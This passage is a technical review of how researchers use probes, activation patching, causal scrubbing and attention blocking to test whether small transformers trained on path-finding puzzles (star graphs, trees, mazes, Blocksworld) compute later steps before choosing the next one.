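# Causal tests of look-ahead in transformers trained on synthetic planning tasks

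## The planning tasks and the ways of intervening on a network

Transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer produces its output one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the input and what it has already written. In a planning task such as a maze, the right first step depends on where the later steps lead, but the network has to commit to it before writing any of them. A transformer that keeps getting the first step right may be working out something about the later steps beforehand, or it may be relying on some cue that happens to go along with the right answer.

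Look-ahead here means that, within a single run, a network computes facts about steps after the next one and uses them to choose the next step. We often can't tell from the output whether a network does this, since a lucky cue and a search can produce the same route. So researchers train transformers on small planning puzzles, change the numbers inside the network partway through a run, and see how this affects the next step.

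### Inside a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, the units of its vocabulary. In an ordinary language model these are words or bits of words. In a planning puzzle a token usually stands for one node of a graph or one cell of a maze. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one vector at each position in the sequence all the way through. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers of the network affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it. For the vector x at one position, layer ℓ does this:

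x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. L is the number of layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

Only attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query at one position and the key at another determines an attention weight, and the head copies the value from the second position to the first in proportion to that weight. In most language models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

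After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. A forward pass is one run from the input to these scores. The network writes no text during a forward pass, so a model that must output the first step immediately has only L layers to search in. If it can write out intermediate steps first, it can spread the search over many forward passes.

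### Four puzzles

The simplest puzzle is finding a path from a list of edges. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, use trees of 16 nodes. In a smaller example, the prompt lists the edges as pairs, say 8→3, 5→2, 2→7, 5→8, then names the goal (7) and the start (5). The model has to continue with 2 and then 7. The edges are shuffled so that the model can't find the route from the positions of the pairs. Any two nodes of a tree have exactly one path between them, so each puzzle has only one right answer.

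Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, use directed graphs without cycles, which need not be trees, and the model outputs only the next node. They point out that the task can also be seen as finding a proof. Each edge stands for a statement such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded", and a path from start to goal is a derivation.

A maze written as text is nearly the same thing. In the format that Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, use, the prompt lists which neighbouring cells connect, again in random order, followed by the origin and the target. Take two rows of three cells, with each cell labelled by row and column:

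- Connections: (1,0)–(1,1); (0,1)–(0,2); (0,0)–(1,0); (1,1)–(1,2); (0,1)–(0,0)
- Origin: (0,1)
- Target: (1,2)

The only route from the origin to the target starts by going left and passes through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). A step right to (0,2) looks promising because the target lies diagonally below and to the right of the origin, but (0,2) is a dead end.

Blocksworld is a much older planning problem in which coloured blocks are restacked one at a time. Suppose a white block sits on a gray one with a black block beside them, and the goal is gray on black with white on the table. The plan has four steps: pick up white, put it on the table, pick up gray, stack it on black. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, give the model the rules, both arrangements and the plan so far, and have it fill in the next colour. They contrast a greedy planner, which considers only the next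 action, with a planner that also considers the actions after it. This small instance can't distinguish the two, because a rule like "move any free block whose destination is also free" solves it without using any information about later steps. The rule fails on harder instances, but the example shows that a model may not need to look ahead to solve a planning task.

The star graph exists to close off such rules. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, define it as a graph in which several equally long chains leave one start node, with the goal at the end of one of them. Here is one with two chains:

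- P → K → R → B
- P → T → M → H

The model's input contains only the six edges in shuffled order, the start P, and the goal. If the goal is H, the correct first step is T. If the goal is B, it is K. A rule that uses only the edges touching P, which are P→K and P→T in both cases, gives the same answer for both goals and so is wrong for one of them. Adding the next edges, K→R and T→M, doesn't help, because neither includes H or B. Working outward from the start, the model has to go three edges deep before it can tell which chain leads to the goal.

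That number, the look-ahead depth d, is how many steps ahead a model must compute to choose the next step correctly. Saparov and colleagues count it as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest rival branch, whichever is shorter, because a search can also succeed by following every rival branch to its end. By their count, d is 3 here.

The path is easier to find by working backward from the goal (backward chaining). The only edge ending at H comes from M, and the only edge ending at M comes from T. There is never a choice of edges in this direction, which is why Bachmann and Nagarajan call the task straightforward and find it remarkable when a model fails it.

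Only the first step tests planning. Once T is in the path, the model can copy the next node from the single edge that leaves T. A score averaged over all the steps of a path is therefore a poor measure of look-ahead. In the maze experiments of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, one small model trained on mazes without forks chose the correct first cell 71.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a randomly picked cell between the first cell and the target.

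### Reading a network and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, the vectors a network computes on the way to its output. Suppose the model has processed the star graph with goal H and is about to output its first step. Researchers could train a probe to predict, from the vector at the final position, which node comes just before the goal. If the probe predicts M here, R when the goal is B, and the right node on thousands of graphs that weren't in its training data, then the activations contain this information.

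Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance, since later layers may never use the property the probe detects. In image-processing transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports positions in the last layer from which a probe reads the count accurately, although altering them has no effect on the output. Altering positions in the middle layers does change the answer, even though the count is hard to read there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truth and falsehood in a language model with 9 billion parameters. Switching off internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random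 features.

A failed probe is weak evidence too, because the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't extract (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

All of this evidence is correlational, meaning that something inside the network varies with a fact about the puzzle. Pictures of attention weights are also correlational evidence, even when they look persuasive. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and got identical predictions. Causal evidence requires changing the internal quantity and finding that the output changes with it.

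Activation patching is the basic way to do that. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with stored activations from a run on a different input. It takes three forward passes. Run the star graph with goal H and store the activations. Run it with goal B. Then run it with goal B again, but put one stored activation from the H run in place of the original. Brinkmann and colleagues measure the effect by the logit difference:

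LD = logit(T) − logit(K)

If LD is 5 in the H run and −5 in the B run, and the patch raises the B run's LD to 4, then that one activation carried most of what made the model answer T. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) expresses this as a recovered fraction, (patched score − B score) / (H score − B score), which is 9/10 here.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of replacement input can change which parts of a network look important, and Asiaee wants every patching score to come with error bars and a statement of which inputs and interventions it averages over. A successful patch shows that the difference between two runs passes through a certain place, but not what the network has computed by then. For example, patching the goal token before the first layer gives perfect recovery, because it is the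 same as replacing B with H in the prompt.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about what information an activation holds. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain activation holds the node just before the goal and no other useful information. Then replacing it with the same activation from any other graph where the node before the goal is also M should not hurt performance. For example, a donor graph with the chain P → Z → M → F has a different goal, F, and a different correct first step, Z, but the node before the goal is still M. If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers T after the swap. If the activation held the goal or the finished answer instead, the swap would bring in F or Z and performance would drop.

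Brinkmann and colleagues score the outcome as the share of performance that survives:

recovered loss = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model loss − random loss)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and the random loss is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. With a model loss of 0.1, a random loss of 2.1 and a scrubbed loss of 0.2, the result is 0.95.

A high score can still mislead, because swapping an activation that has no effect leaves the output unchanged. The experimenter therefore also has to show that swaps which violate the hypothesis make the network perform worse. Redwood Research concedes that the method cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. It argues for using real activations from other inputs because zeros and averages put the network in states it never reaches in normal use. The experimenter then can't tell, it says, whether the output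 changed because information was missing or because the state was unusual.

That objection applies to attention blocking, where researchers cut or weaken a head's attention to certain tokens. Saparov and colleagues set single attention weights to zero, or to a large value, and check how far the logit of the model's original answer falls. Men and colleagues set the keys of chosen tokens to zero in every layer, then make one earlier step visible again and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. A zero key yields a matching score of zero, which still leaves some attention weight, so the block is incomplete. On the star graph, suppose the model no longer answers T when the pair T→M is blocked, but still does when K→R is blocked. The model was then using the correct edge, T→M, which doesn't touch the start.

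It is harder to draw a conclusion when blocking has no effect, because two heads may do the same job. As Kadem and Zheng note, removing either one alone then has little effect, even though removing both would severely damage performance.

Feature toggling works on a finer scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, which a researcher can switch on or off individually. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, look for features that represent single connections between maze cells. They switch a feature on by setting it to the highest value it reached in a sample of mazes, and off by setting it to zero. In the six-cell maze above, a researcher could switch on the feature for the missing connection (0,2)–(1,2). If the model then steps right instead of left, even though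 the prompt still has a wall there, it is acting on the edited map.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Studies of planning in transformers can mean three things, and they don't always keep them apart.

One claim is that the model has a world model, an internal representation of the environment, such as which cells connect. Under Spies and colleagues' demanding definition, this representation must preserve the environment's structure and affect what the model does. A probe can show that the structure is preserved. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reconstructed whole mazes from the vector at a single token. They also examined attention heads that seemed to follow the path, but called that analysis correlational and left interventions to future work. Showing that the representation affects what the model does requires editing it, and feature toggling is well suited to that.

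Another claim is that the model has a plan, meaning a representation of its own later steps. A model could represent the current state of the task without having a plan, so the two need separate tests. In Blocksworld, Men and colleagues train one probe for where the blocks are now and another for the colours the model will name in later steps. Probes are the natural tool for finding a plan, but they need a baseline because the later steps may be partly predictable from the prompt.

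The most important claim about look-ahead is that the model computes its next step from later ones. Finding a plan in the activations doesn't establish this. Suppose the model picks T as its next step by some shortcut, and a later layer then computes that M comes after T. A probe would find M before the model has written anything, even though M played no part in the choice of T. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the model's representation of the later step and see whether the earlier step changes too.

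Patching can provide evidence of look-ahead if the donor graph is well chosen. In the star graph with goal B, the activation under study should hold R. Suppose we replace it with the version holding M, taken from the donor graph whose first step was Z. If the model still answers K, it wasn't using that activation. If it answers Z, the activation carried the donor's finished answer. If it answers T, the later layers used M to find the node before it in the original graph, which is very hard to explain without look-ahead. Blocking distant edges gives weaker support for look-ahead, since it shows that the model relies on information about later steps but not how it uses that information.

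Toggling a feature can be evidence of either a world model or look-ahead, depending on where the edited connection lies. If the edit opens a wall beside the current cell and the model changes direction, this shows only that the model uses its internal map. In the six-cell maze, the missing connection does not touch the origin, so if switching it on reverses the first step, information about a later step has affected the current choice.

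A paper's title is a poor guide to which of these it tests. Men and colleagues write about look-ahead planning, but their main hypothesis is about what a probe can detect, which makes it a claim about a plan.

### Why the models are small

Almost every test above depends on knowing what the network should be computing. A small puzzle has few correct algorithms, and researchers can easily write down each one with its intermediate result at every stage, which nobody can do for a model writing an essay. Researchers use these results as labels for probes and as hypotheses for causal scrubbing.

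Researchers can also generate as much training data as they need. Saparov and colleagues generate graphs throughout training, 883 million for some models, and filter out any that appear in the test set. Graphs drawn at random mostly have a d of 1 or 2, so a model trained on them gets little practice at searching further. They therefore built a second collection with d spread evenly up to 20, designed so that shortcuts don't help. Choosing the data this way rules out rival explanations before anyone examines the network's internals.

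Researchers can also search small networks exhaustively. Brinkmann and colleagues train a model with about 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head, so they have six heads to test. BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 144. Elhage and colleagues gave a similar reason for studying transformers of two layers or fewer when GPT-3 already had 96. They explained that they were starting with the simplest models and working upward.

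Men and colleagues depart from this method in their Blocksworld experiments, which use two language models of about 7 billion parameters, pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on the puzzle. These models are closer to the systems people use, and it is an open question how far findings from small models apply to those systems. But the experimenters have much less control, because they did not choose what the models learned before fine-tuning.

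## Backward chaining in trees, tested by swapping activations

Brinkmann and colleagues traced how their small path-finding transformer chooses its next node and tested most of their account by swapping activations between trees.

### The puzzle and the model

Each tree has 16 nodes and 15 edges, and no node has more than two children. The path always runs from the root to the goal, which is a leaf (a node with no children). In one example from Brinkmann and colleagues, the root is 10, the goal is 9, and the correct output is 3, 1, 15, 9. The root has a second child, 14, and as on the star graph, the edges at the root aren't enough to determine which child leads to the goal.

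The model has six layers with one attention head each and was trained on 150,000 trees. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10^20 possible labelled trees, so the training set covers less than one in a quadrillion, and memorising it would not help with a new tree. The model got the entire path right on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

Brinkmann and colleagues sort their results by path length, the number of edges from the current node to the goal, which is only an upper limit on the look-ahead depth d. By the count that Saparov and colleagues use, d also can't exceed the length of the longest alternative branch, so if the root's other child is a leaf, d is 1 however far away the goal is. The longest paths are not the hardest, because a node with only one child requires no choice, and a path of 15 edges uses all 16 nodes and has no forks. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language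 Models*, retrained the model and found that early in training it did worst on paths of intermediate length. They attribute this to the trees being more balanced at those lengths and so having more forks.

### Climbing one edge per layer

The model mainly uses backward chaining, starting at the goal and climbing towards the root. For example, a tree's root, 1, might have two children, 4 and 5, with the path to the goal running 1–4–7–9–12. The prompt ends with the goal and then the root, so the model computes its first step at the final token, 1.

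The head in layer 1 prepares the ground. For every edge in the list, it copies the starting node to the position of the end node, so that the position of the 12 in 9→12 now holds both 9 and 12. It can't copy in the other direction, because a position receives information only from earlier ones. The same head also copies the goal to the final position, which now holds 12 as well as 1. Then the climb begins:

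- Layer 2 finds the edge that ends at 12, which is 9→12, and writes 9 to the final position.
- Layer 3 finds the edge that ends at 9 and writes 7.
- Layer 4 finds the edge that ends at 7 and writes 4.

Node 4 is a child of node 1, so it is the right first step. Layer 5 can climb one more level and write 1, the path's current node.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this "deduction heads". A deduction head finds the edge ending at a given node and copies that edge's starting node. It can do this only because layer 1 has already put both ends of the edge in the same place. The name is modelled on induction heads, which are common in ordinary language models and work in the opposite direction. After seeing A followed by B, an induction head predicts B when A appears again.

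Layer 1 does the preparation, so the climb can cover at most L − 1 edges, which is five here. After the model outputs 4, it climbs again from 12 at the new position, and this time the right answer is 7.

The final position therefore holds a whole chain of nodes, and the model has to pick the correct one. Brinkmann and colleagues don't fully explain how it does this. They observe that when the root is four edges from the goal, the sixth head stops acting as a deduction head, so something in the network must detect that the chain has reached the root. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (2023), a hackathon report on an earlier model of the same design, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues guessed that the feed-forward networks detect this, but their only evidence was attention patterns.

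The evidence for the first two layers is good. After layer 1, a probe can decode both nodes of an edge from the position of its end node with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1.00 is perfect.) At the position of the starting node, the score is only 0.19. The score of a probe for the goal at the path positions rises from 0.03 to 1.00. Brinkmann and colleagues also multiplied out the weights of the first two heads and found, as expected, that the layer 1 head attends from the end of each edge to the token just before it, and the layer 2 head matches a node with the edge that ends there. From layer 3 on, the feed-forward networks mix the signals too much for this kind of calculation, so the case for the later deduction heads rests on swapping activations.

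### Swapping head outputs between matched trees

The hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes to the final position the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, and that nothing else in its output matters. For layer 3 in the example, this is node 7, two edges above the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues test this by causal scrubbing. They look for a second tree that has the same node at the same height above its own goal. Its path might be 3–10–7–2–14, where 7 is again two edges above the goal, although the root, the goal and the correct first step are all different. Then they replace the layer 3 head's output in the first tree with its output in the second. If the hypothesis is right, both outputs represent node 7, and the swap should not hurt the model's performance.

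For paths of up to five edges, the model keeps close to 100% of its performance whichever head's output Brinkmann and colleagues swap. On longer paths, this still holds for the heads in the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 makes the model confidently wrong. The score is negative when the model does worse than uniform guessing, and the scale of their plot goes down to −200%. On long paths, then, the heads in layers 5 and 6 must be doing something other than climbing one more edge.

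A head that does nothing would also pass this test. The damage at layers 5 and 6 shows that a swap can hurt the model on long paths, but it is little evidence about layers 2 to 4. Sheshadri and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence with their earlier model, which they ran on the same tree with two different goals. They looked at the fork where the two correct paths split. Moving the activation at the goal's position from one run to the other before the first layer had a large effect on which branch the model preferred. Moving it after that layer had little effect, because the head had already copied the goal elsewhere. Patching the current node's position had a very large effect. So the choice of branch depends on the goal, and the information passes through the current node's position, where the climb is supposed to happen.

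Neither group reports the most direct test. In the example, suppose that 5, the root's other child, has a child 8. One could replace the 7 that layer 3 writes with an 8 and leave everything else alone. If layer 4 then wrote 5 and the model stepped to 5, that would be strong evidence that the model computes its first step from a later one. The matched swaps show what each head's output contains, and the goal swaps show that the choice depends on what happens at that position. One can only infer from these results that the model computes each node in the chain from the one before. The inference is fairly safe because the weights of the layer 2 head perform exactly this kind of lookup.

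### Goals more than five edges away

Some paths in the data have more than ten edges, so a model that could climb only five would often have to guess. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also climbs from nodes other than the goal. It does this at register tokens, which are positions whose own content isn't needed and which the model uses as working memory. A register token may be a comma between two edges, or the starting node of an edge, since layer 1 has already copied that node to the end of the edge. Layer 1 also copies some node of the tree to each register token, and in the following layers the deduction heads climb from that node as they do from the goal.

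Suppose the path is 2–13–6–1–4–7–9–12, with seven edges, and the model is at 2. After layer 4, the final position has climbed from 12 to 9, 7 and 4, while a register token that started from 4 has climbed to 1, 6 and 13. The two chains share node 4. If the final position copies what the register token holds, which is called path merging, it gains three edges in a single step and reaches 13, the correct next node.

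Brinkmann and colleagues call the starting nodes of these extra climbs subgoals, but the goal can't affect which node a register token starts from, because the edge list comes before the goal in the prompt. The choice depends mostly on the node's label. Over 1,000 trees, the register token at position 36 usually started from node 6, wherever that node was in the tree. It switched to another node when node 6 was a leaf or hadn't yet appeared in the list. The researchers traced this preference to the weights of the first head, which match certain positions with certain labels.

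So the model starts climbing from roughly random nodes and relies on one of them being useful. This is likely to work in such small trees. A path of 10 edges passes through 11 of the 16 nodes, so a random node is on it about two times in three. In a tree with a thousand nodes, a few random starting points would rarely be on the right path, and a model would need many more register tokens or a different method.

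Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the register tokens hold partial paths by training a probe on the tokens' activations after layer 4. The heads attend almost entirely to one position at a time, so the researchers could use the attention patterns to determine which nodes each register token should have collected. The probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. Because its labels came from the model's own attention, the result mainly confirms that the information the heads copy can still be decoded from the activations.

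The patching experiment is more convincing. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. They measured the effect at forks, where the model must choose between two children, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a large effect beyond that. Under the hypothesis about the main climb, the final position can cover five edges by itself, so the register tokens should begin to matter at six, and an unrelated mechanism would be unlikely to start at the same place.

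However, the swap replaces everything at those positions, not only the partial paths. It also supplies wrong partial paths from another tree, which could cause more errors than having none. The paper does not test a matched swap for register tokens, in which the donor tree's register token holds the same partial path. That test would have shown whether the path is all that matters. Brinkmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the partial paths do not account for everything.

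How the model joins the pieces is still unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that they were confused about what the last two layers were doing, and Maltoni and Ferrara still list the merging mechanism as an open problem.

### The order of the edges

The model trained on shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed it only on lists in backward order, which start with the edges at the leaves and end with those at the root. This may matter because Sheshadri and colleagues, in their earlier model, saw climbing at the edge positions themselves. With the edges 8→7, 7→14 and 14→10 in the list, the position of the 10 attended to the edge that ends at 14 and later to the one that ends at 7, collecting ancestors as it went. A position can do this only if the edge above it in the tree comes earlier in the list. In backward order it never does, so the published analysis covers the one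 arrangement in which the model cannot climb this way.

Brinkmann and colleagues have only preliminary observations on other arrangements, which suggest similar mechanisms with minor variations, such as different register tokens. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, provides independent evidence that order affects what a transformer of this kind can learn. Small transformers trained on star graphs with fully shuffled edges and standard training failed even on graphs of nine nodes. The task became learnable when the edges of each chain kept their order from the start outwards, with the chains still interleaved. In that arrangement, each edge can collect information from earlier edges in its chain.

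### Favouring children that are not leaves

The last two heads also do something that has nothing to do with climbing from the goal. They raise the scores of the current node's children, provided that these are not leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead and regard it as a fallback for cases in which the climb and the register tokens are not enough. Their probes show the information arriving late in the network (F1 scores out of 100):

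| What the probe predicts | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children of the current node | 0.00 | 47.88 | 98.20 |
| Whether these children are leaves | 0.00 | 49.71 | 95.76 |

The mechanism is simple. The two heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its end node and raises the logit of its starting node. Every node already in the path also lowers its own logit. If all the contributions had a size of one, the totals would be:

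- A child of the current node that has one child of its own gets +1, because the heads skip the edge that would have lowered its score.
- A child of the current node that is a leaf gets 0.
- A leaf anywhere else gets −1.
- A node elsewhere with one child gets 0, since the two contributions cancel.

By these sums, a node elsewhere with two children would get +1, as much as the child the model should favour. But Brinkmann and colleagues say that the contributions for such nodes roughly cancel out, so either the real sizes differ or another part of the model corrects for this.

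At a fork where one child is a leaf and the goal is further away, the rule is always right, because that leaf is a dead end. In Saparov and colleagues' count, d is 1 at these forks. When both children have descendants, the rule can't distinguish the right branch from the wrong one, because it doesn't use the goal. It still works well on long paths, because in trees of this size they have few forks and leave too few nodes to form long side branches. A high score on long paths is therefore weaker evidence of deep look-ahead than it appears.

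As a causal check, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing experiment but left intact the information that the last two heads carry from the end nodes of edges and from the register tokens. The model then kept most of its performance at all path lengths, which confirms that the problem on long paths lies in those two streams of information. The result doesn't show that the heads compute the leaf rule, because the experiment preserves these contributions without testing what they contain. The evidence for the rule itself comes from the probes, the weights and a worked example.

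### Retraining the model

All these results come from one trained network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in the training settings or the random starting weights can lead to a different algorithm. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a recent example, in which one training run reached comparable accuracy on long-distance cases with a different layer doing the specialised work.

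Maltoni and Ferrara's study is the closest thing to a replication. They started from the original code and data, kept the same model size, and reached 99.9% accuracy after about 50 passes through the training set. They confirmed the findings but also changed three things.

The original code calculated accuracy per token, which is more lenient than requiring the whole path to be right. Maltoni and Ferrara counted an answer as correct only if the whole path was right, so the high accuracy does not depend on the more lenient measure.

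They also used a single token for each node. Brinkmann and colleagues had used different tokens for the same node at the start and the end of an edge, which spared the model from working out which end it was reading, and had listed this among their limitations. The retrained model did equally well, since the position in the pair gives the same information.

The most serious problem was a bias in the trees. The generator built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in label order, so any parent off that path had a lower number than its children. An edge from a higher number to a lower one, such as 14→3, therefore showed that 14 was on the path. At a fork between 14 and 5, a model could pick 14 from that edge alone, without working backward from the goal or even reading it.

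A transformer can exploit this bias. Maltoni and Ferrara also trained models on a yes-or-no version of the task, which only requires predicting whether the leaf is reachable from the root. These models reached 80–90% accuracy with the biased trees and 50–60% without the bias, not much better than guessing.

If the original model had relied on this shortcut, its deduction heads could have been idle and still passed the matched swaps. There are two good reasons to think it didn't. The model retrained without the bias finds whole paths just as well, and in the goal swaps of Sheshadri and colleagues, the preferred branch changed with the goal while the tree stayed the same, which a rule that doesn't depend on the goal can't explain. Some doubt remains because Maltoni and Ferrara inspected attention and decoded activations but did not repeat the interventions, so the causal results still come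 from a model trained on biased trees.

Two other studies attribute simpler mechanisms to small path-finding transformers. *GraphGhost* (2025) examines a five-layer model by circuit tracing, which maps how parts of the input and internal features contribute to an output. It concludes that the model relies on associations between tokens, without explicitly modelling logical structure. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes token merging and memorisation of structures as the core mechanisms.

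The first description is compatible with deduction heads, since matching 12 and copying 9 is an association between tokens. Whether a series of such lookups amounts to logical structure is debatable, but the swaps are informative either way because they test which node each lookup returns. Memorised structures, a real alternative, would poorly explain 99.9% accuracy on new trees whose labels carry no information.

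### Look-ahead without search

As on the star graph, walking back from the goal involves no choices. Every node of a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so the model never reaches a dead end or has to backtrack. Going down from the root, it would have to choose a branch at each fork.

Maltoni and Ferrara show how much the direction of the path matters. They trained a two-layer model without feed-forward networks on the same kind of trees. It reached only 54% after 50 passes through the data when asked for the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two passes when asked for the same path from leaf to root. Writing from leaf to root takes just one lookup per output token, since the model has already written the node whose parent comes next. To write from root to leaf, the model needs nearly the whole chain before it can write anything.

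Theoretical work supports this. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that solves both versions of the puzzle by writing out its steps. To get from the root to the goal, it works in two stages, starting with the backward path. The puzzle is hard for Brinkmann and colleagues' model because it must do the backward part within its six layers, without writing out any steps.

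Whether the climb is search depends on the definition. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) require a searcher to choose among alternatives, remember what it has explored and backtrack when a branch fails. They say that trees largely remove the need for genuine search. Sheshadri and colleagues count any iterative procedure for deciding which action to take towards a goal, which includes the climb. The narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes following a chain from comparing options, and the climb only follows a chain.

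Backward chaining is still look-ahead in the sense of this report. The model computes nodes 9 and 7 before node 4, although they come later in the path, and it reaches 4 through 7. It does all of this in one forward pass, before writing any of the path.

Calling this planning may be too generous. The model looks up parents, and these count as "later steps" only because the puzzle asks for the path in the opposite order. The same computation would answer "who is the great-grandparent of 12?", which nobody would call planning. But a sensible person would solve the puzzle the same way, and a model that searched through the branches of a tree would be wasting effort. The lack of search reflects the puzzle, so neither it nor the model's success on trees shows whether transformers can search. The only part of the model that compares a node's children is the leaf rule, which ignores the goal.

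Learning more requires graphs in which a node can have several parents, so that the path back from the goal can also branch. Sheshadri and colleagues began this work by training a second six-layer model, with four heads per layer, to find shortest paths in graphs where every node is reachable from every other. In its first three layers, they found heads much like those in the tree model. One copies the goal, the next attends to edges one step before it, and the next to edges two steps before it. They also found heads that attended both forward and backward along the edges, which they had not seen in the tree model. They did not intervene on this model, so these findings are correlational.

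Climbing one edge per layer is also slower than a transformer needs to be. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, for k ≥ 3, a k-layer transformer can check what is reachable within 1 + 2^(k−3) edges, because each additional layer can double the distance that the stored information covers. Six layers can therefore cover nine edges, compared with five for the climb in the tree model. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training is not guaranteed to find them. Saparov and colleagues report that transformers trained on directed graphs learned something close, merging sets of reachable nodes at every node in parallel.

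## Parallel search in directed graphs, tested by perturbing attention

Saparov and colleagues trained their transformers on directed acyclic graphs (directed graphs without cycles), where the path back from the goal can branch. In the paper's smallest example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, and the model has to get from 8 to 6. Going back from 6 leads to 3, which has two parents, 8 and 2, and only 8 is the start.

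The model outputs only the next node, here 3. It has six layers with one attention head each, and its input holds up to 128 tokens, enough for a graph of up to 41 nodes. The paper gives the hidden width as 16, but the vectors must be longer, because they have a separate coordinate for each of the 128 positions.

Unlike the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues, this model has no causal mask and keeps each token's identity and position in separate coordinates of the input vector. Without the mask, a position can receive information from later positions as well as earlier ones, and the order of the edges doesn't limit what the model can work out. The separate coordinates let researchers erase either the identity or the position without changing the other.

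### Three kinds of training graph

Written as a formula, the count of look-ahead depth that Saparov and colleagues use is

d = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

Here |P| is the number of edges on the path from start to goal, and the Sᵢ are the rival branches, which share no node with that path after the start. In the small example, 8→3→6 and 8→4→1 both have two edges, so d is 2.

They trained separate models on three kinds of graph. For the "naive" graphs, the generator puts the nodes in order, gives each one between one and four parents from the earlier nodes, and picks a start and a goal at random. In these graphs, d almost never exceeds 6. The "star" graphs are those described earlier, with varying numbers and lengths of chains.

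To build a "balanced" graph, the generator first chooses d, then lays down a chain of d edges from start to goal and attaches one or more rival chains of d or d + 1 edges to the start. At this point the graph is nearly a star, and a model could exploit the fact that the start has no parent and every other node has exactly one. So the generator adds a chain that leads into the start, and then extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. These extra nodes attach mostly to nodes that already have many edges.

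These are some of the models' accuracies on new graphs:

| Trained on | Naive | Star | Balanced, d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 12 | d = 14 | d = 16 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive graphs | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Star graphs | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced graphs, d up to 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
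| Balanced graphs, d up to 12 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The accuracy of the model trained on naive graphs drops sharply between d = 4 and d = 5. It rises again at larger d only because guesses are more likely to be right. At d = 20, the path and one competing chain take up all 41 nodes, so guessing between the start node's two children scores 0.5. At d = 5, there is room for several competing chains, so guessing scores lower.

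The star-trained model scores at least 0.92 on balanced graphs at every depth, but only 0.65 on naive ones. The balanced graphs evidently have enough of a star at their core for a model trained only on stars to do well on them. A high score at large d therefore doesn't prove that a model can search an irregular graph. The naive test covers irregular graphs, but almost entirely at small d. The model trained on the full range of balanced graphs does well on all three tests, which is good evidence that it searches, though no test combines large d with graphs as irregular as the naive ones.

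After training on values of d up to 12, the model's accuracy was 0.99 at d = 13, 0.96 at 14 and 0.84 at 15. It had fallen to chance by 17.

### Reconstructing the algorithm in five steps

Brinkmann and colleagues started from a hypothesis about their model and tested it. Saparov and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require knowing the algorithm in advance. For one input at a time, their method reconstructs which attention operations copied information from one position to another, in which layer, and why.

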